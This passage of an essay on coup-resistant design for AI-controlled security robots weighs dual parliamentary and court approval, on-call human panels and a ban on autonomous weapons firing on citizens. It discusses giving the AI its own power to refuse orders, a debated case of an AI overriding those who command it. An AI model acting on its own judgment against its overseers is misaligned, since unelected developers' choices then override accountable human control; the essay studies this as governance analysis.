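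If parliament and a court must both agree, a single stolen key is no longer enough to deceive the robots. But the ministry can still act alone, while parliament has to wait for a court. South Korea's constitution gave the Assembly the power to demand an end to martial law by itself, and this design would have taken that power away. The requirement works much better if it also applies to the ministry. If the robots may not use force against legislators unless both parliament and the court have approved it, they never start clearing the chamber on the ministry's orders alone, and soldiers gain nothing by blocking the news of a vote. However, the robots also can't forcibly evacuate members during a real bomb threat without those approvals, although human police still could.

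The AI's own judgment is the only protection in the table that needs no vote, ruling or phone line. The main objection is still that nobody elected its developer. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) distinguishes AI that enables a dictator from AI that becomes one, and points out that both are problems of unchecked power. A defender of this design could reply that the AI needs only the power to refuse, much like the soldiers in Parsons's argument, and that people would remain free to do the job themselves. That reply is sound while there are enough soldiers and police to do the job, but Forethought worries that there may not be.

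For the human panel, designers could borrow from *Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026), which proposes that each AI company set up an internal court. Its five to seven full-time staff would decide hard cases about how the company's models should behave and publish their reasons, and the models would learn from the rulings. The court would not be an emergency service. Meta's older Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about social media posts, issued fewer than 250 rulings in five years, or about one a week. Darmon and Reed blame this partly on its part-time members and its position outside the company, and say that a newer private body decides thousands of cases a year.

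A panel could do much of its work beforehand, which would help when the machine has only eight minutes. For example, it could rule in January on whether a vote held in a hotel counts, and the machine could apply that ruling in June. A few members could be on call for new questions. Protecting the panel itself is harder, because an attacker who can detain four of its seven members controls it. Detaining members would gain an attacker less if they were spread across several cities and had alternates, and if the robots were barred from using force while the panel was unreachable. A company's internal court would be the wrong body to decide which parliament is real, so a legislature would have to choose the panel's members some other way.

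These designs can be combined, because the machine can follow different rules for different actions. In the parliament building, one authenticated act could stop the removal of members, while the guards would stay at the doors unless a second source confirmed an order to leave. Force against legislators would need approval from both parliament and the court. The AI could flag a suspicious ruling for the panel to review.

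Even requiring approval from both the legislature and the courts would have done little in El Salvador by September 2021, when the president's allies controlled the legislature and had chosen the constitutional judges. In such cases, the remaining protection would be a limit that no vote or ruling can lift. Forethought tentatively suggests a ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave any uprising to human soldiers, who could still refuse to act.
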